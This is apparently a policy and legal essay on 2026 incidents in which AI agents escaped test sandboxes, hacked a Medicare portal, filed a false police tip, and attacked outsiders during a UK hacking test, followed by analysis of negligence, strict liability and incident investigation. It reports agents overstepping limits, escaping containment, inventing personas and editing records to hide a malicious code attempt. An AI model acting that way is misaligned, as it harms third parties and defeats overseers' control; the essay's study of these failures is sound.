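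Irregular has explained much less than Anthropic. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that in August the company wouldn't say whether other clients had had the same problem. Lahav published 11,000 words on AI security that month without explaining what had gone wrong. He has since told an audience in London that the fix was "very straightforward" and took less than a day. Nothing published so far suggests that the fault was hard to find, although an easy fix doesn't rule that out.

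An outside investigation by METR may yet fill some of the gaps. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it broader access than it had at OpenAI. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the break-ins by early December 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic is about how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation of the break-ins. METR's interviews with staff could matter more than the transcripts, which can't show who was supposed to close the connection or whether anyone was supposed to check.

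## Incidents on live websites: a UK government test, a Medicare portal and a police tip line

Anthropic and Irregular meant their test environment to be closed, but in three other incidents in 2026, the operators deliberately gave their agents access to live websites. The agents could reach outsiders without any containment failure, so fault depends mostly on the limits the operators set. The most recent of the three incidents became public first, which makes it easy to judge the earlier two by warnings that nobody had received when they happened.

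| | Medicare portal | Police tip line | UK government test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 19 June | 18 July | 25–28 July |
| Operator found out | by 12 August | 28 September | 28 July |
| Operator told those affected | 10 September | 7 October | by 4 August |
| Public found out | 24 September | 9 October | 4 August |

OpenAI announced its agents' break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, three days after the police tip and four days before the trouble in the UK test began.

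### The Medicare portal

In June OpenAI set an agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get unpublished data from a government health institute and failed. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It got in without a password, read parts of the portal's program files and left a small test file on the server.

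OpenAI meant the agent to use the web, and the agent broke a limit set by the portal itself. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says the portal kept refusing the agent's requests and the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

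The later alert of 27 June that Axios reported can't count as something OpenAI knew on 19 June. OpenAI could also fairly say that it hadn't asked this agent to hack anything. Someone who sends an agent to look up statistics naturally worries more about wrong answers than break-ins, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

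But the agents that first misused OpenAI's package service in May were filling in spreadsheets, not hacking, and some staff noticed the problem around the end of that month.

OpenAI staff may also have known that agents were using a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that this activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. Outside researchers inferred from this that employees had found out. Their knowledge would count against OpenAI here only if the visits came before 19 June.

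An agent doing research on the web will often run into logins and refusals, so how it responds to them is one of the first things to test. OpenAI could have done this with a dummy website that denied it access. Thinking of that test didn't require foreseeing an attack on Medicare, and the sightings in May were a particular reason to run it. The people who set up the research task may not have heard about those sightings, but that excuses them more than it excuses the company.

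### The police tip

In July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July Claude worked on a page from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. It filled in the form and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. Claude also asked the police to get in touch, but left the contact fields blank.

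The tip went to spam, and no investigator received it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them about it.

According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, sign in to a site, open an account, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in and send forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, which is plausible for a model told to make up tasks. If so, the instructions are mainly at fault.

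None of the July disclosures is a reason to fault those instructions. Hugging Face had announced an attack two days before the tip, but even OpenAI didn't yet know whose agents were responsible.

The list of forbidden actions is better evidence of foreseeability. Whoever wrote it had already imagined Claude doing unwanted things on strangers' websites, and filling in a form is one of the most ordinary things people do on a website. It was therefore foreseeable that false information would reach a real organisation, even if nobody thought of a murder inquiry. Anthropic could easily have added "don't submit forms" to the list.

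Those words might not have been enough. Search Engine Journal reports that in another evaluation, Anthropic asked the same model to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Blocking submissions would have been safer but somewhat less realistic.

Anthropic's conduct afterwards is open to stronger criticism. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes police as saying that Anthropic shut down the automated process behind the tip when it found the tip on 28 September. That suggests the process was still in use until then. If so, Anthropic left it running for more than two months after OpenAI's announcement, while it paused and rebuilt its hacking tests. The July disclosures don't make the instructions of 18 July any worse, but they make Anthropic's failure to reread them in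 August harder to excuse.

### The UK government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge over 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, and it had the developers' classifiers switched off. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

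In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on alert people.

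Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, about one in five, but that isn't a reliable rate. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. OpenAI's trouble in May had also begun with an impossible task, but OpenAI published that only on 26 August, so AISI could not have learned from it. (Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.)

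AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". That criticism would hold even without the news from OpenAI. AISI's job is to measure what models can do, so few organisations were better placed to notice that the old judgment was out of date.

AISI also describes its settings as common practice in testing advanced models, but that defence failed for the tugs' owner in *The T. J. Hooper*. AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in its hacking tests, where the risk was greatest. However, such controls reduce realism most in hacking tests, and AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to attack outsiders.

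### When a warning at one operator counts at another

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July played the same role for hacking tests as the textbook warning in *Roe* did for anaesthetics. Anybody who ran hacking tests for a living could be expected to read it within a day or so. But it counted as knowledge only if it described a danger that the reader's own tests shared and the reader had enough time to act on it.

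The announcement was a warning to AISI, although AISI might say that it was about a hidden flaw in a closed sandbox, whereas its own sandbox held. The announcement showed that agents in a hacking test, with classifiers off, would attack a real company to do well in the test. OpenAI's agents had to find an unknown flaw first, but AISI's agents could use the connection AISI had given them, so the warning applied more strongly to AISI than to a lab whose tests were closed.

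New network controls might take weeks to build, but a test can be stopped quickly. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July. After a public warning, testers therefore have a duty to pause and check for problems well before they have to rebuild anything.

Anthropic later confirmed that it halted its hacking tests on 23 July because of a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, so one company did treat another's accident as a reason to check its own tests. Stopping was easier for Anthropic because it had already found worrying transcripts. AISI had no such evidence, and only three working days passed between OpenAI's announcement and the first bad behaviour, on a Saturday. Failing to react in that time was a fairly small fault compared with not revisiting an old risk judgment for several generations of models.

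AISI can't be faulted for missing the warning in Anthropic's report of 30 July, because its runs had ended two days earlier. The report would have been the most useful warning, since it described Mythos 5 publishing a malicious software package during a test, which is close to what the same model did at AISI. Anthropic had found that incident by Friday 24 July, the day before the trouble at AISI began, but AISI's account mentions no warning from Anthropic. A phone call that Friday might have prevented the incident at AISI, though that is a lot to expect from a company one day into an inquiry. Still, a lab that supplies a model without its classifiers knows who is testing it, and it can pass on a suspicion long before it has a report ready to publish.

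An incident that a company hasn't noticed or disclosed cannot count as something other organisations knew. Neither Anthropic nor AISI could have known in July about the breach in Australia, because OpenAI had not yet discovered it. If OpenAI had found the breach within a week and made it public, Anthropic would have learned, about three weeks before the police tip, that an agent on an ordinary web task could misuse a government site.

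Anyone who repeated AISI's test after 4 August with open internet access and no written limits could hardly have called the result unforeseeable.

### Late detection and late notice

Hindsight bias is much less of a worry when judging whether an operator told its victims in time, because the operator, like its critics, already knew what had happened when it made that decision. Detecting an incident requires some foresight, but only very general foresight. Anyone who runs agents on other people's websites should expect some of them to misbehave, and so should check what they did.

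OpenAI took about 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and nine to report it. AISI found the trouble three days after it began and told GitHub, the site that hosted the code project, within a week of that. (The comparison flatters AISI, which had 122 runs to look at, while OpenAI's review covered billions.)

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice, and he also objected to how it did so, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. It said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts".

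That is a poor excuse for a 29-day delay. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, began checking the flaw on a Monday and had confirmed it by Tuesday. OpenAI couldn't properly test somebody else's server, so it had reason to report the flaw early. During the delay, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

The Australian government lost some time too. According to Information Age's timeline, the email went unread for almost 36 hours, until a "daily sweep" of the mailbox, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. A call to somebody senior would probably have saved most of those nine days. The government's systems had also failed to detect the breach in June, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why.

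OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". The type of intruder may have been new, but companies have been telling each other about security breaches for decades.

OpenAI had made a better argument about the German wiki. TechRadar quotes it as saying that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't "look like traditional security incidents". That is reasonable for notes left on a wiki, and maybe for a false tip, but an intruder reading files on a government server does look like a traditional security incident.

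The Philadelphia police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip was unacceptable. Anthropic replied in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the tip and several similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". The company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police replied that their own safeguards had limited the impact and that this didn't make the conduct less serious. They are right, because Anthropic wasn't responsible for the spam filter that stopped the tip. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent up to 81 days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

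Most of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip. By 9 September it had finished the wide search of its transcripts reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), but it was looking for cases as serious as its break-ins and could easily have missed a web form. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which compares well with OpenAI's 29, though it could have told them everything they needed to know in one sentence on the first day.

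## Proposals for liability without fault, and for investigation without blame

Most of the verdicts so far depend on what somebody should have foreseen, and people judge that badly once they know what happened. Some lawyers would therefore make foreseeability matter less. A law could require a lab to pay for its agents' break-ins no matter how careful it had been, and investigators could look for the causes of an escape without deciding who was careless.

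### Dynamite and hacking tests

A tunnelling company can take every precaution and still blast a rock through somebody's roof, so American courts make it pay for the roof without asking whether it was careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply the same rule to advanced AI. By the AI companies' own account, Porcaro argues, models are getting better at hacking and guardrails are imperfect, so a serious risk to other people's computers remains even if everyone takes care. A victim might then be able to collect the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or the customer using it. (Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, had made a similar case in 2024, with a neighbour's pet tiger alongside the dynamite.)

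Liability without fault would spare judges and juries from having to work out, from cutting-edge research, what reasonable care would have looked like. Take the earlier example of a $2 million barrier and an escape that would do $50 million of damage. A lab that honestly puts the risk at 2% expects to pay $1 million in damages, so it doesn't build the barrier, and if its agents escape, it pays the $50 million. No jury has to decide afterwards whether 2% was a reasonable estimate or whether the designer was careless to rely on it. The lab also has a reason to get the estimate right, because if the true risk is 10%, it will pay an average of $5 million in damages to save $2 million.

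The proposal may not, however, cover the break-in that prompted it. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this rule only to activities that threaten injury or property damage, not financial loss or data theft. Hugging Face would therefore face the same obstacle as in a negligence claim, unless a court extended the rule or a state legislature wrote a new one.

### Evidence a company would rather not have

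Negligence rules can also discourage companies from looking for danger. If a lab studies its sandbox and records a 2% chance of escape, a future claimant can use that record as evidence against it. A lab that never studied the risk can still be held responsible for what it should have found out, but that is harder to prove. The argument for liability without fault is that a lab that had to pay in any case could study the danger freely and would waste less money on procedures that mainly make it look blameless.

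In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan agrees that the problem is serious but doubts that strict liability would solve it. Even under strict liability, evidence that a company knew of a danger could increase what a claimant receives, because juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct.

Strict liability would also make companies more wary of evidence that their model caused the harm, since a claimant would have little else to prove. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, but a company that lets anyone download the model can't. The missing logs make releasing a model for download, the riskier option, more attractive under either rule. But under negligence the company must also worry that a court will find such a release careless, a worry that strict liability removes.

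The same reasoning applies to break-ins during tests. Anthropic, for example, had to search its own transcripts to find its break-ins. A company may search less thoroughly if it has to pay for every break-in it finds, or if it fears being found careless. Either rule therefore needs a separate duty to keep and search records. Ramakrishnan likewise wants regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking how companies investigate risks.

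### Losses too large to pay

Negligence may also work better when a disaster would bankrupt the company. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage, but the developer is worth only $5 billion, so it can't lose more than that. It chooses among three safety programmes. The last two columns below show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for the developer under strict liability | Total for society |
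|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the basic one is best for the developer. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer should choose it, because it would cost the developer $50 million rather than $60 million. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would save money by keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy. So negligence can give a better incentive than strict liability, but with these figures it can't produce the best result for society, however well the court judges. The argument has little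 to do with the break-ins of 2026, because the labs could presumably have paid for the damage.

### A malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. A victim who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could get the case to a jury, which could find the developer negligent without further evidence but wouldn't have to. One possible test of a malfunction is whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it. Another is whether it violated users' or outsiders' clear expectations of safety.

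Victims may need this help because they could struggle to find an expert willing to testify. Many of the people who understand advanced models work for the labs, used to work for them, or depend on them. Former lab employees founded many of the leading organisations that test models for danger, and those organisations need the labs' cooperation to get access to the models.

The proposal extends to AI the inference Denning described in *Roe*, that an unexplained injury was caused by negligence. The lab could answer that inference by producing its design documents.

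But the jury would know the outcome and could rely on it alone, without naming any precaution the lab had failed to take, so hindsight bias could strongly affect the verdict. A judge could limit this bias by telling jurors that the inference weakens once they know how the agents got out, which is how the Court of Appeal treated the cracked ampoules. In a hacking test, jurors would also need to remember that the lab had told the model to attack something, so the break-in may be better evidence about the sandbox than about the model.

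### Defects nobody could have discovered

European law combines liability without fault with a defence based on what people could have known. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the maker of a defective product to compensate anyone the product harms, even if the maker took reasonable care. The directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires.

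The maker escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. Because the test refers to the "objective state" of knowledge, the maker can't rely on its own ignorance. It probably can't rely on its competitors' ignorance either, the way the anaesthetist in *Roe* relied on his colleagues'. A maker that can still update its software after the sale keeps control of it, and what researchers learn during that period seems to count as well.

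Member states can remove this defence. A country that already does so may keep its law if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A country may also introduce a new law of this kind, but only for specific categories of product, for reasons of public interest, and no more broadly than necessary.

The defence would be awkward to apply to an unknown software flaw, because any flaw looks discoverable once it has been found. OpenAI's agents reached the internet about three hours after the July tests began, so someone with enough skill could evidently have found the flaws they used.

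The directive partly guards against hindsight. A court can't call a product defective merely because a better one came out later, so building a stricter sandbox after an escape wouldn't by itself make the old one defective. But if a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to do so. A sandbox sold to customers would be that kind of product, so an escape would count against it.

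Hugging Face could not have claimed under these rules, which compensate only individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes. A maker also owes nothing if it never put the product on the market or into service, which may exclude research models in a lab's own tests. Ramakrishnan notes that American product liability similarly doesn't cover models that escape from internal tests.

### Where hindsight comes back

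A court must still decide whether the lab's activity was dangerous enough for strict liability. Under the American rule, that depends partly on whether the risk was foreseeable, which the judge has to assess already knowing about the accident.

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a clear line between dangerous and ordinary abilities. A court that found the ability to carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure abnormally dangerous would still have to decide about the ability to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code. The sensible test is how much harm each ability is likely to do, which a negligence court would consider anyway. American courts are also reluctant to call a common activity abnormally dangerous, so strict liability might stop applying as more companies build models that can hack and the danger grows.

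*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also criticises applying strict liability to all AI. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would limit strict liability according to the nature of the remaining risk and who can reduce or insure it. For instance, a company whose AI gives financial advice shouldn't have to pay for a market crash, because it can neither control nor insure that risk. Logue is writing about physical harm, but the same reasoning makes a hacking test with the safeguards off a fairly good candidate for strict liability, since the lab chooses the model, the sandbox and the day. A legislature could name that activity in a statute so that judges wouldn't have to classify it after an accident.

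Courts must also decide which harms are too remote. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), a company's blasting frightened the mother minks on a farm in Washington State, and they killed their young. The state's supreme court refused to hold the company strictly liable, because the harm did not come from the flying rock or violent shaking that make blasting so dangerous.

Suppose Hugging Face had closed its site for two days after the break-in, and a start-up relying on it had lost a contract. A court would have to decide which risk made OpenAI's test dangerous and whether the lost contract fell within that risk. It could describe the risk narrowly or broadly, as the judges did in the cases of the exploding lamp and the erupting bath.

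### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow asked whether people should run some systems at all. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that certain systems will have accidents even under flawless management. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned, so small faults combine. They are also so tightly linked that one failure causes the next before operators understand what is happening.

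The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this theory to the Hugging Face break-in and draws a partly reassuring conclusion. In 1988 a Cornell student released a program to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made it overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The accident led to the founding of a computer emergency response team. The article recommends treating the 2026 incidents as similar lessons and building the capacity to respond, instead of banning categories of experiment.

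Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits part of what happened at OpenAI. Nobody had planned for agents to use the package service, which was partly a precaution, as a way out. But OpenAI's staff had weeks of warning, whereas the operators in Perrow's theory have almost no time to react. The open connection in Irregular's test environment wasn't a normal accident, because a routine check would have found it.

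If some accident is inevitable, a designer deserves less blame for the particular failure and more for failing to plan for accidents. The designer can put alarms beyond the sandbox barrier, make the test easy to stop, and decide beforehand whom to call if an agent gets out.

Responsibility for taking the risk then falls on whoever decided to run the system. Weil has argued that negligence law can't cover this decision, because a negligence claim depends only on which precautions were missing. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing Lord Reid's opinion in *Bolton v Stone* that if cricket can't be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. The developers all said they had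 taken reasonable precautions.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that labs can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. A lab that accepts this can't call its next escape a surprise, so it has to argue that the test was worth the risk.

Perrow wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning systems of this kind. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that society may decide, deliberately or by default, that the accidents cost less than the redesign. That could well be true of a break-in that mostly exposed material about a test. But Hugging Face had no say in the decision and bore some of the cost, which is a good reason to make the lab pay even when nobody was careless.

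The claim that accidents are inevitable can also become an excuse. Some road deaths are inevitable, but that is no defence for a drunk driver. A critic quoted in Scientific American worries, much as Hannes Cools did, that talk of AI "going rogue" hides people's decisions. Perrow's theory implies only that some accident would have happened eventually, so a lab that relies on it should have to show that good management would not have prevented this particular accident.

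### Inquiries that teach and inquiries that blame

Under the international rules for air accidents, investigators aim only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand documents and testimony, but claimants can't use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Pilots and engineers therefore have less to fear from answering frankly. Victims can still sue using other evidence.

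AI companies face no comparable inquiry. Only the staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June can explain why they let the test continue, and they would probably talk more freely to an investigator who wanted to know how the alert had looked to them than to a hostile politician. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and its response for a planned Senate investigation. Such an inquiry is also useful, because the public has an interest in knowing whether a company behaved badly, but it gives the company a strong reason to have lawyers write the answers.

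On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and to have outsiders lead, or at least review, the inquiries into the worst ones. The outsiders would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for anything that had rewarded the behaviour. They might also remove some of that data to see how it had affected the model. This could take weeks or months, whereas METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI, and the company's own investigation was outside their scope.

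METR's proposal is mainly about why agents misbehave, whereas an air-accident investigator would also ask why the people in charge thought they were acting sensibly. Arnold and Llerena, two critics quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body with powers like the Safety Board's because, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident needed OpenAI's consent. Such a body would need good records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep logs of an agent's actions, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools.

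Investigators who blame nobody can still suffer from hindsight bias. Because they know how the agents got out of the sandbox, they may recommend a rule about package services when the next agents will get out some other way.

The findings of investigations without blame can also affect how blame is assigned later. In May 2026 METR published a review of 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all contributed information. METR meant the review to assess risks, but after its publication none of those companies could credibly say in July that such escapes were unheard of.

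Liability without fault would make blameless inquiries easier. Engineers have less to lose by explaining a mistake if their company must pay whether or not they made one, although punitive damages would still give them some reason to be cautious.

### Rules written before the accident

Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI companies, objects that courts define reasonable care only after somebody gets hurt, and that the judges and jurors who decide aren't experts. By the time of the verdict, the field may have changed too much for companies to use it as guidance. Fathom wants experts to write the standard in advance and keep updating it. On PBS, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, called for evolving industry standards like those in finance. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, six members of the House of Representatives proposed security audits by government-accredited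 auditors (Reuters, 2026).

Such a standard would also help with hindsight bias, because a reviewer would not have to estimate any probabilities to check whether the lab followed it. Rachlinski recommended standards of this kind to courts for the same reason.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027.

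The accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) quotes President Trump calling it "self-policing", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies will set the standards themselves at regular meetings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

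How well these standards protect against hindsight will depend on their wording. The companies have agreed to announce controls to ensure that models do not get into other systems "in unexpected ways". Because that wording describes an outcome, every escape would break the rule, however good the sandbox was, and reviewers would again judge the design by its result. An auditor can check a precaution, such as "Before each test, try to load a public web page from every machine", whether or not anything escaped.

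Companies that write their own rules may make them easy to meet. Judge Hand's remarks in *The T. J. Hooper* suggest that a court needn't accept such rules as reasonable, and a lab that broke its own rule would have trouble arguing that the rule was too strict. Rules also go out of date, as AISI's acceptance of open internet access did. The standard could require a new review whenever a lab tests a much more capable model or another lab reports an escape.

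Even a good standard covers only the dangers its writers have thought of. A rule about checking connections would probably have caught the one Irregular left open. But a standard written in April 2026 might have required only that a sandbox have no direct internet access and pass the lab's own tests, and OpenAI could have met both requirements.
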